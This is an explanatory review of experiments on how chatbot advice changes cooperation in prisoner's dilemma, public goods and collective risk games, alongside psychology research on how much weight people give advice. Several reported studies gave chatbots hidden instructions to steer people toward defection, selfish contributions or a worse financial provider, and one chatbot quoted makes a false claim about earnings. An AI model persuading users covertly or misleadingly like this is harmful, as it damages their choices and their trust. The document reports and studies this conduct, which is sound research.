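# How AI advice shifts human choices in social dilemmas

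## What is a social dilemma, and what can advice change in it?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person earns more by not cooperating, but all earn more if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. The best-known case, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*, is the tragedy of the commons, in which people with free access to a resource overuse it until it collapses. Smaller cases are common. Suppose four households on a private road have agreed to pay into a fund for gravel, and nobody checks who has paid. The evening before the money is due, a member of one household describes the arrangement to a chatbot and asks whether to pay the full share.

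The reply might be that most of the benefit from any one payment goes to the other three households, that people in such arrangements usually hold something back, or that nobody could blame a family on a tight budget for paying less. All three nudge the person towards paying less, but the first affects their understanding of the payoffs, the second their guess about what the neighbours will pay, and the third how bad they would feel about paying less. Economists have begun to use a handful of simple games to test what happens to cooperation when people take such questions to an AI system.

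### The games

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists call it the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about prison sentences that Albert Tucker made up for an audience of Stanford psychologists. The game is a little older than the story. Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The payoffs below come from an experiment on chatbot advice in *AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

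| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Defect | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 7 points instead of 5. If the other player defects, defecting earns 2 instead of 1. So someone who cares only about their own points will defect whatever they expect the other player to do, and two such people get 2 each when they could have had 5 each. But in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, which Aharon and colleagues cite, 50.6% of choices were cooperative.

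The public goods game carries the same conflict over to a group; Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, describe it as a prisoner's dilemma with n players. Each player decides how much of their money to put into a shared pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. In a common version, four players start with 20 tokens each, and a player who contributes g earns

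20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player, a loss of 0.6, but returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot holds 60 and each player receives 24 from it. The fourth player also keeps the original 20, for a total of 44. Contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute is called free-riding. If only one player contributes everything and the others contribute nothing, the contributor ends up with 8 and the other three earn 28 each.

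Some failures to cooperate have a different structure, which game theorists call a coordination game. In the stag hunt, as described in *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 points each, and two who hunt hares get 1 each. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 2. Neither is tempted to cheat, because the best reply to a partner who hunts stag is to hunt stag too. A hunter should go for the stag whenever the chance that the partner will is at least one in three.

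The weakest-link game is the version for groups. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, had the same people play it right after a public goods game with the payoffs above. Each player earned 20 − g + 1.6 × (the smallest contribution in the group). Full contributions again give 32 each and zero contributions 20 each. But a player who drops to zero while the others stay at 20 now earns 20, instead of the 44 they would earn in the public goods game, and the other three earn nothing. A player who trusts the others to contribute fully therefore earns the most by doing the same.

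The difference can reverse an adviser's recommendation. An adviser who considers only the client's earnings and is sure that the others will cooperate recommends cooperating in a coordination game, but defecting in a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game. In the latter two games, the adviser would recommend defecting whatever the others did.

### Conditional cooperators and what they believe

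People contribute in public goods games largely because many of them are conditional cooperators, who cooperate to the extent that they expect others to. The standard way to identify them is to ask each player how much they would contribute at each level of average contribution by the others. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, did this for the four-player game with 140 students in Zurich, using whole-number averages from 0 to 20 tokens. The answers could determine the students' real earnings, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. As the others' average rose, 55% of the students contributed more, 23% contributed nothing throughout, 12% contributed more up to a point and then less, and 10% fitted no pattern.

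These shares vary between studies. Atella-Suri and Kube counted 73% to 80% conditional cooperators and 12% to 13% free-riders among participants in Bonn. Some of the variation may come from how researchers classified participants, since Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, found that the criteria were not always the same. When they pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people and reclassified everyone, they still found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent, and people who contribute regardless of what others do were very rare.

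Contributions in repeated games usually fall, even when most people are conditional cooperators. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that they typically start at 40% to 60% of the social optimum and then decline steadily. Fischbacher and Gächter's students also played ten rounds in groups that changed each time, and in all six sessions, both their contributions and what they expected others to contribute fell. Contributions would fall even without free-riders, because most conditional cooperators only partly match what others give.

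The students' average table was roughly 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others contributed on average. If everyone followed this table and expected the others to repeat their last contributions, a group starting at 8 tokens each would drop to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8, then to 2.1, and settle near 1.7, even with no free-riders. The real decline was gentler, about 0.6 tokens a round, because the students only partly adjusted their expectations to what they had just seen and gave somewhat more than the amounts in their tables.

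People's choices in a social dilemma depend heavily on two kinds of belief. A descriptive belief is what a person expects others to do. A normative belief is what a person thinks is right to do, or thinks that others consider right. Atella-Suri and Kube asked about all of these. In the groups where nobody was allowed to use AI, people expected others to contribute 7.8 tokens on average, considered 7.3 appropriate themselves, and guessed that others would consider 8.6 appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) adds that a person's own view of what is right often predicts their behaviour poorly, and that their guess about what others think is right often predicts it better.

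Together, the two kinds of belief sustain a cooperative norm, a shared expectation that people cooperate and ought to. Most people follow the norm while they believe that others follow it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* (2006) that such a norm turns a game like the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The payoffs in points stay the same, but people who accept the norm prefer to cooperate as long as enough others do. Wolff (2017) describes the extreme case, in which two perfect conditional cooperators can settle stably on any contribution level, high or low, provided both contribute the same fraction. According to Bicchieri, a person who stops expecting enough others to follow the norm goes back to playing the original game selfishly.

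### What advice can change

Advice can change a player's understanding of the payoffs, which could reduce cooperation because some of it may rest on confusion. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* describes two experiments, by Ferraro and Vossler (2010) and by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in which people played against computers, so that nobody else gained from their contributions. About half were still classified as conditional cooperators, even though they had answered control questions about the game. They had little reason to be generous to a computer, so some of them had probably misunderstood what their tokens did. An accurate explanation of the payoffs could lead such a player to stop cooperating, even if it didn't mention morals or other people.

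But confusion does not explain everything. Fischbacher and Gächter started their experiment only after every student had answered ten control questions correctly. They also point to an older experiment by James Andreoni, in which contributions recovered after he restarted the game. People who had simply learned that free-riding pays would have had no reason to start contributing again.

Advice can also change a player's beliefs about others. An adviser can do this directly by saying what most people do. A recommendation can do it indirectly if the player suspects that the other players are getting the same one. Finally, advice can change how bad a person feels about taking advantage of someone. That feeling depends partly on normative beliefs, because people are more comfortable free-riding when they have come to think that nobody minds.

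*Do the Right Thing* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2014) separated beliefs from moral cost using one-paragraph messages. Students at Berkeley played a public goods game in pairs, with a new partner and 10 points to divide each round. After round ten, a message appeared on the screen. One version stated the golden rule (treat others as you would like them to treat you) and explained that this meant contributing all 10 points. Another gave the utilitarian argument for doing the same, a third simply suggested it, and a fourth said that game theory assumes selfish players, who would contribute 0. The fifth was blank.

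In the next round, contributions rose by 3.3 points after the golden rule, by 2.5 after the utilitarian message and by 1.9 after the bare suggestion. They also rose by 0.5 after the blank screen, since a pause alone tends to revive cooperation a little. They fell by 0.1 after the game-theory message. Over the whole second half of the game, the game-theory message did not detectably lower contributions compared with the blank screen. This is only weak evidence that selfish advice is harmless, because contributions were already low by round ten and could not fall much further.

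Two follow-up experiments examined why the golden-rule message raised contributions. In one, players knew that the chance of their partner having seen the same message was at most 50%. The increase in contributions shrank from 3.3 points to 1.5, so part of the original effect had come from expecting the partner to be influenced as well. In the other, some players knew that their partner had seen a blank screen and didn't know what the player had read. Those who read the golden rule still raised their contributions by 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 for those who saw a blank screen. Expectations about the partner cannot explain that gap, which leaves the players' own preferences as the remaining explanation.

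The experiments establish that both channels exist, but we can't tell from them how much of the effect belongs to each. If the two effects simply added up, the message should have worked less well in the experiment that shut the expectations channel than in the one that only narrowed it, but it worked better. The experiments also differed in length and pay. Neither channel kept contributions up for long in the basic game, where the effect of the moral messages faded over the following rounds. The effect lasted only when players could also pay to reduce a partner's earnings.

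### A small model of the last two channels

The prisoner's dilemma from earlier is enough to show how beliefs and moral cost fit together. Let p be the chance, in the player's own estimate, that the other player cooperates. Let m be the cost, in points, that the player feels from defecting on someone who cooperated. Defecting on a defector costs nothing. The two choices are then worth

- cooperate: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p
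- defect: (7 − m)p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + (5 − m)p

Cooperating is at least as good when (m − 1)p ≥ 1, or, for any m above 1, when p is at least 1/(m − 1).

For a player with m = 3, the threshold is 0.5. Defecting on a cooperator feels like 4 points, less than the 5 from cooperating. The player is now in a stag hunt and wants to do whatever the other player does, which is an example of Bicchieri's transformation. If p is 0.6, cooperating is worth 3.4 points and defecting 3.2, so the player cooperates.

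Suppose the player now asks for advice. If the answer makes the other player sound less reliable and p drops to 0.4, cooperating is worth 2.6 and defecting 2.8, so the player defects. If the answer instead leaves p at 0.6 but makes selfishness seem more excusable, and m drops to 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.67. Cooperating is then worth 3.4 and defecting 3.5, so the player again defects. An observer could tell the two cases apart by asking the player to estimate p, but not from the choices alone.

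The threshold rises faster as m falls. Lowering m from 6 to 5 raises the threshold only from 0.2 to 0.25, while lowering m from 3 to 2 raises it from 0.5 to 1, where the player must be certain that the other will cooperate. Below 2, even certainty is not enough to make the player cooperate. The same advice can therefore have almost no effect on a person with strong scruples but lead a person with moderate scruples to defect.

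A player with m = 1 who has misread the 7 in the table as a 5 also has a threshold of 0.5, and will cooperate with a partner who seems trustworthy enough. Once the player reads the table correctly, they will never cooperate, however trustworthy the partner seems.

The values of m and p are invented for illustration, and real people do not measure their discomfort about defecting in points. The result also depends on the assumption that the player doesn't mind defecting on a defector. Suppose instead that defecting on anybody bothers the player as much as losing k points. Then cooperating is the better choice when k is at least 1 + p, so a player with k = 1.5 cooperates only if p is 0.5 or lower. Hearing that others are less cooperative would make such a person more cooperative. A few of Fischbacher and Gächter's students did fill in tables showing that they would contribute less as others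 contributed more, but far more students showed the opposite pattern, as the version with m implies.

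## How much do people follow advice, and does it matter that an AI gives it?

Advice can change a player's beliefs or scruples only if the player gives it some weight. Psychologists have long measured how much weight people give to advice, mostly by asking about things unrelated to cooperation, such as the date of a historical event or the rent of a flat.

### The weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question with a number, sees an adviser's number, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer moves:

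weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a player in the public goods game plans to contribute 10 tokens, a chatbot recommends 2, and the player contributes 7. The player has moved 3 of the 8 tokens between the plan and the advice, so the weight is 0.375. A weight of 0 means the player ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the player followed it exactly.

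Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events and then showed them other students' guesses. On average, they moved 27% of the way from their first answer toward the advice. In the paper's sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the first answer is 1905 and the advice is 1830, so an average shift would give a final answer of about 1885. Moving halfway would give 1867 or 1868, closer to the correct date of 1869.

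Moving halfway toward the advice is the usual benchmark when neither person is likely to know more than the other. Suppose both guesses are right on average and their errors are independent, each with variance V. A final answer that gives the advice weight w has variance ((1 − w)² + w²)V, which is lowest, at 0.5V, when w = 0.5. At w = 0.27, the weight Yaniv's students gave advice, the variance is about 0.61V, so they would still get almost four fifths of the possible improvement. This fits his results. The students' average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice, and by his calculation, giving it more weight would have helped only slightly more.

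The typical weight across studies is somewhat higher than 0.27. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Participants' opinion of the adviser predicted the weight better than the advice's actual accuracy did. The true average may be a little lower than 0.39, because the meta-analysis found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature.

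An average can also combine very different reactions. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies and separated people who declined the advice from those who adopted it and those who compromised. Compromise was the most common reaction overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised.

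The distinction matters more in a public goods game than in a quiz. If eight players plan to give 10 tokens and a chatbot tells each of them to give 2, an average weight of 0.375 could mean that all eight give 7, or that three give 2 and five still give 10. The total is 56 tokens either way, but in the second case the five generous players can see that the others gave only 2, and the conditional cooperators among them may well give less in the next round.

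### Why people discount advice

Morin, Jacquet and colleagues reviewed five types of experiment in *Social information use and social information waste*. They found 45 studies in which adults used information from other people too little and 4 in which they used it too much. Researchers agree much less about why adults underuse this information.

*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* points out that people discount advice even when they receive it before seeing the question. They have no first answer to anchor on at that stage, so anchoring, or failing to move far enough from a first answer, could explain at most part of the discounting.

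A second explanation, from Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) and Yaniv's later paper, is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. This would explain why the more knowledgeable half of Yaniv's students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. It would also explain why, in a follow-up, knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer but 0.17 to advice far from it.

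*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* cites an experiment by Soll and Mannes in which participants could no longer see the cues behind their first opinion, but discounted advice as much as before. This counts against the idea that people sensibly compare the reasons on each side. It could still be that they look for new reasons to support whatever they already think.

People can give advice too little weight even when they are told how good the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers of different quality. In one of the two experiments, participants received explicit descriptions of their own performance and the adviser's. They still gave too much weight to their own judgement, and they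 lost the most accuracy when the adviser was good.

General stubbornness can't explain why people discount advice, because they make good use of new evidence from their own experience. Morin and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the results. But if people discount advice partly because it comes without reasons, they should discount a chatbot's advice less than a stranger's bare number, since a chatbot can give reasons for its recommendation and answer objections.

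### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Machine advisers may lose theirs more easily than human advisers do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and then choose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, a term that now covers any tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from a machine.

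Four years later, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported evidence of the opposite tendency. Participants followed advice more closely when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people, whether they were making estimates about an image, predicting how popular songs would become or predicting who would find whom attractive. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

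The two findings are compatible because a person can prefer an algorithm to a stranger, prefer their own judgement to both, and turn against the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes a more general rule. Whether people prefer an AI or a human depends on whether they think the AI is more capable at the task and whether they think the task calls for attention to them as individuals. When people considered the AI more capable and saw no need for personal attention, they favoured it by 0.27 standard deviations. In all other cases they favoured the human, by 0.50 standard deviations.

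It isn't obvious where a social dilemma belongs in this scheme. A person who asks a chatbot how to earn the most tokens is asking an arithmetic question, and may trust a machine to get it right. Someone in the household on the private road who is deciding whether to pay for the gravel might think that good advice depends on knowing the neighbours. The meta-analysis would predict appreciation in the first case and aversion in the second, even though both situations have the same structure.

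Bailey and colleagues found that when people knew little about the adviser, they moved 55% of the way towards advice on subjective or uncertain questions, compared with 35% on questions with a definite answer. But a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues found that people were more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks than in objective ones. So a person who is unsure what their neighbours will do may be more open to advice than usual, but less open to it from a machine than from a friend.

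The preference for AI in the 2025 meta-analysis was stronger in measures of attitudes than in measures of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate the advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it, in an attempt to reconcile conflicting studies. Evidence about people who must decide is more useful for understanding cooperation.

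### What people do with a chatbot's advice

Most of the older studies used statistical models or numbers labeled "algorithm". Chatbots are different because they write their advice in ordinary language and many participants already use them.

People can doubt a chatbot's competence and still find its advice useful. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) tested this with advice from ChatGPT 3.5 on problems such as climate change and personal health. According to emlyon business school, participants who knew the advice came from an AI considered its author less competent than a human, but they still valued the advice and were just as likely to share it with friends and family. Those who had a good experience with AI advice were more likely to choose it again.

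Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, a paper they revised in 2026, measured the weight of a chatbot's advice directly. Students in Osaka read 30 news articles, some by people, some by an early language model and some by both. For each article they estimated what percentage a human had written, saw advice, and estimated again. The advice came from ChatGPT, running the GPT-4 model, or from other students. Fu and Hanaki later repeated the experiment with new students and added advice from linguists. These were the average weights:

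| Source of advice | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.592 | 0.505 |
| Other students | 0.326 | 0.322 |
| Linguists | not tested | 0.551 |

The students discounted each other's advice about as much as earlier research would suggest, but moved their answers more than halfway towards ChatGPT's advice. The quality of the advice can hardly explain the gap. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering 50% would score 0.603, ChatGPT's advice scored 0.721 and advice from the first group of students scored 0.719. The linguists' advice scored 0.692, perhaps because nobody paid them for accuracy, but in 2025 it received the most weight. The participants did not see the correct answers until the end, so they had to rely on how good they expected each source to be.

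ChatGPT may have had an advantage here because the task was to recognise text written by a machine, which is close to the situation in which the 2025 meta-analysis predicts appreciation. Each source supplied only a percentage, so people gave ChatGPT's advice this much weight without seeing any reasons for it.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment from Bayreuth in which a chatbot could argue for its recommendation. Online participants chose between two providers of virtual index funds that tracked the same index. One provider charged a lower fee on each purchase, and the other charged a lower fee at the end. Once a participant had decided how much to invest each period, one provider was better whatever the index did.

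As an invented example, suppose provider A charges 1 on each purchase and 5% at the end, while provider B charges 3 and 2%. A person who invests 100 per period keeps (100 − 1) × 0.95 = 94.05 with A and (100 − 3) × 0.98 = 95.06 with B, before gains and losses on the index. Those gains and losses multiply both figures equally, so B always leaves this person with more. For a person who invests 50, the figures are 46.55 and 46.06, so A is always better. Most people would not see this at a glance, so advice could help them.

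The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had instructions to promote a randomly chosen provider. Compared with people who had no advice, the share of participants who chose well was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Participants were poor at telling whether its advice would prevent a mistake or cause one.

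Human advisers who earned a commission for steering people towards a provider also influenced choices, but less than the chatbot did. A chatbot that participants believed came from their bank raised good choices by 9.9 points more than these advisers did when promoting the better provider, and lowered them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Professional financial advisers had more influence than the lay advisers, but less than the chatbot. The bank label, which came with a disclosed financial interest, made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence.

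It is less clear why the chatbot was more persuasive. It sent about as many messages as the human advisers, used similar arguments and gave a clear recommendation about as often, though its replies tended to be longer. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and these ratings accounted for a considerable share of the gap. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

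### Confidence cues

A confidence cue is wording or a number that signals how sure the adviser is. People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) showed participants two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were more extreme than their record justified. Participants preferred this overconfident adviser, whom they considered more knowledgeable, to the better calibrated one.

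Following the more confident adviser makes sense if advisers are usually more confident when they are right. People can't easily tell whether this is true of language models. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people read models' answers with explanations and estimate how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer.

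But a good confidence cue helps only if people use it well. In the moving-dots experiment by Zonca and colleagues, two of the advisers were as accurate as the participant and equally confident on average. One was more confident on the trials it got right, with a correlation of about 0.7 between confidence and accuracy, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. A careful participant would use the first adviser's confidence and ignore the second's. Participants adapted somewhat to the different advisers, but they gave their own confidence too much weight compared with the adviser's and often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to the current trial.

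More specific cues may work better. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people decide when to adjust an AI's forecast in unusual cases. There is otherwise little evidence on how an adviser's confidence affects the weight people give advice. Bailey and colleagues found only a few studies that had recorded the adviser's confidence.

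A chatbot giving advice in a social dilemma can state a fact and a guess with the same confidence. In a public goods game, it might tell a player "you will earn more if you contribute nothing" and add "the others will probably hold back too." The first claim follows from the rules, but the second is a guess, because the chatbot has no information about the other players. The player may trust the guess as much as the arithmetic. If the player is a conditional cooperator, who contributes when others do, and already understood the payoffs, the guess is the part that could change their decision.

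### What carries over to social dilemmas

The studies in this section show that people often follow a chatbot's advice, sometimes more than advice from their peers. The same methods are harder to apply to cooperation, partly because a contribution is not an estimate. A student who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 is off by 36 years, but a player who contributes 10 tokens hasn't made that kind of error. The argument for moving halfway toward the advice therefore doesn't apply to contributions, and a weight of 0.375 is neither too high nor too low. A player's guess about what the others will contribute does have a correct answer, so researchers can score it and calculate a separate weight of advice for it.

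The weight also doesn't measure the size of the change. A player who goes from 10 tokens to 7 after hearing "2" has the same weight, 0.375, as a player who goes from 20 to 14 after hearing "4", even though the second player's change takes twice as many tokens out of the shared pot.

When the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero. Fu and Hanaki had to drop 116 of 2,610 answers (about 4%) for this reason. The share could be much larger in a public goods game, where some people contribute nothing from the start. If a chatbot recommends 0 to a player who already planned to give 0, the weight is undefined, but the advice may still make the player less likely to reconsider later. When the advice is close to the first answer, the weight can become very large. A player who planned to give 10, was advised to give 9 and gave 7 has a weight of 3, which can distort the average of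 a small group.

Researchers also usually record a weight of 0 when people move away from the advice, as Bailey and colleagues note. This does little harm in studies of dates and prices, where people seldom move away from advice. But a player who dislikes a selfish recommendation might raise a contribution from 10 to 12 after being advised to give 2. The weight is then −0.25, and recording it as 0 would hide that the advice backfired.

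Many social dilemmas offer only a choice between cooperating and defecting, as in Aharon and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment with chatbot advice. A natural measure of how much people follow advice in these dilemmas is the switching rate, which is the share of people who change their answer after receiving advice that differs from it. Suppose 60 of 100 players first choose to cooperate, a chatbot tells everyone to defect, and 15 of the 60 switch. The switching rate is 25%. Some people change their minds without any advice, so the experiment also needs a group that answers twice without advice. If 10% of the cooperators in that group switch to defecting, the advice accounts for the other 15 percentage points.

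The Bayreuth experiment compared people who received advice with people who did not, without asking anyone for a first answer. This removes the risk that participants stick to a first answer just because they have given one. But the comparison shows only the net effect. If selfish advice makes ten people defect and provokes ten others into cooperating, the advice will seem to have had no effect.

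*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a finer measure for choices between fixed options, scoring separately how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and how inclined they are to take advice at all. Only the second score applies directly to a social dilemma, where whether "defect" is correct may depend on whether the player cares about points or fairness.

Even a well-measured shift doesn't show that the player trusted the adviser. A conditional cooperator might expect the others to give 10 tokens on average and plan to give 10 as well. A chatbot then recommends 2. The player thinks this is bad advice but suspects that the others have consulted the same chatbot and that some will follow it. The player now expects an average of 7 and gives 7. The weight of advice is again 0.375, the same as for a player who found the chatbot's reasoning fairly convincing. Someone else in the player's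 position might give less because the recommendation provides an excuse, as in experiments on advice that encourages dishonesty.

As in the earlier model of the prisoner's dilemma, researchers can't tell from a player's choice alone what caused it, so they also need to ask players before and after the advice what they expect others to contribute.

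## Does advice from an AI change how much people cooperate?

Across the experiments, people cooperated less after talking to a chatbot instructed to discourage cooperation. Results are mixed on whether a chatbot can also raise cooperation for long, and on whether people follow a chatbot more closely than they follow another person. Few of the experiments tested a chatbot that gave advice without being told which side to take.

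### A chatbot with hidden instructions

The most direct test so far, by Aharon and colleagues, used the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which two cooperators earn 5 points each and two defectors earn 2 each. They recruited 500 people in the United States who were familiar with chatbots. Each person made a single choice in a game with another real participant, and each point was worth 10 pence. Before choosing, 400 of them had four minutes to talk to a chatbot running GPT-4o, while the other 100 chose without talking to one.

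The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote cooperation to some players and defection to others. All 400 knew that the other player had access to the same chatbot. Some also knew which choice it promoted and that the other player knew this too. Only 8 players wrote nothing to the chatbot, and the median exchange was four messages long.

Among players who didn't know about the bias, the defection chatbot lowered cooperation compared with having no AI, while the cooperation chatbot made no clear difference. The cooperation chatbot did lead these players to expect more cooperation from their partners, and the defection chatbot led them to expect less. Players who knew about the bias also shifted their choices and expectations in the direction the chatbot promoted, although the researchers had predicted that they would ignore the advice as unreliable.

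Aharon and colleagues presented these results at a conference in July 2024. Their slides show the cooperation rates only as charts, and Ploner's *Publications* page lists no paper from the experiment, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

The result for the cooperation chatbot may be weak because the study had too few players to reliably detect a modest increase in cooperation. If the groups were equal, each had about 100 players. With cooperation near 50%, two groups of that size must differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. In January 2024, Aharon and colleagues planned to recruit about 200 players per group, which would have lowered that threshold to about 10 points.

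The cooperation chatbot also had a worse argument than the defection chatbot. In one exchange, the defection chatbot recommended defecting because it "typically offers a beneficial outcome regardless of the scenario." That is vague but essentially right, since a defector earns more than a cooperator whatever the partner does. In another exchange, the cooperation chatbot told a player that cooperating "ensures they maximize their potential earnings." That is false, as anyone could see from the payoff table, where a cooperator can earn at most 5 points and a defector can earn 7.

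A better cooperative adviser could have pointed out that when both players cooperate, each earns 3 points more than when both defect. But this is a reason to cooperate only for players who care about their partner or expect their partner to choose as they do, so the chatbot advising cooperation had a harder case to make than the one advising defection.

### Following an adviser with a known bias

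When both partners have the same chatbot, it is less odd for people to follow its advice even after learning that someone told it to recommend defection.

Take the player from the threshold model who cooperates only if the partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Suppose that 60% of partners would cooperate without advice. If a chatbot urges all of them to defect and persuades one in four of the would-be cooperators, the share falls to 45%. A player who foresees this should defect, even if they dismiss everything the chatbot wrote. Conversely, if only 40% would cooperate without advice and a chatbot that urges cooperation persuades one in four of the rest, the share rises to 55% and the same player should cooperate.

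Drivers rely on traffic lights for a similar reason. Even when a light's timing has nothing to do with the traffic, a driver with a green light can expect the cross traffic to stop, because those drivers have a red one.

This reasoning applies only to conditional cooperators. It works best when the advice is common knowledge, meaning that everyone receives the same advice, knows that everyone else has, and knows that everyone knows this. The informed players in the experiment came close, although they couldn't see what the chatbot had written to their partners.

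Players may also have followed the chatbot's advice because its arguments persuaded them. An adviser's bias is a good reason to distrust its guesses, but players can check an argument about payoffs against the payoff table, and if the argument is sound, it doesn't matter who made it. Some players may have taken the chatbot's instructions as a hint about what the researchers hoped to see.

Players' reported expectations fit the explanation based on the partner, but players reported them after choosing, and a person who has just defected may prefer to think that the partner did the same. A cleaner test would pair an informed player with a partner who had no chatbot, much as Dal Bó and Dal Bó paired readers of the golden rule with people who had seen a blank screen. If the informed player still moved towards the recommendation, expectations about the partner could not be the reason.

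### Repeated advice in a group

Testing whether the effect of advice lasts requires repeated choices. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play five rounds of a collective risk game, in which a group must collect enough money to prevent a disaster, here a fictional flood. Each round, every player received 10 tokens and could contribute any number of them. A full group of five needed 30 tokens, an average of 6 each. If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that they would all lose their remaining tokens for that round.

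This game is closer to a coordination game than the prisoner's dilemma is. If the other four players contribute a total of 24 tokens, a fifth player who adds 6 keeps 4 for certain, while one who adds nothing has only a 20% chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. If the other four contribute nothing, the fifth player can't reach the target alone, so any contribution is wasted. Players may still be tempted to give less than 6 and hope that somebody else makes up the difference.

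Players in the control groups chose once per round. Players in the other groups made a first choice, then read a fixed message or talked to an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could revise their choice afterwards. The researchers instructed the assistant to encourage either higher or lower contributions. In the personalised versions, it also adapted its arguments to the player's result on a test of how people divide money between themselves and others.

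| Advice | Average contribution (of 10) | Rounds in which the group met the target (of 5) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed cooperative message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The fixed message had almost no effect over the whole game, so a second chance to think cannot explain the AI assistants' effects. The cooperative assistants raised contributions mainly in the first round, after which the effect faded, while the selfish assistants lowered them in all five rounds. The personalised selfish assistant reduced the average contribution by only 0.9 tokens, but this was enough to make many groups miss the target, because the control groups gave barely more than the 6 tokens per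 person they needed. Players with that assistant also earned 19 cents less than players without advice.

By a crude measure, the selfish and cooperative assistants were about equally persuasive. The selfish ones typically suggested contributing 2 to 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested about 1 token more. For each token of suggested change, the average contribution changed by roughly 0.3 tokens with the cooperative assistants and by 0.2 to 0.45 with the selfish ones. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour seems easier to entrench than cooperative behaviour, but the selfish assistants also asked for a bigger change.

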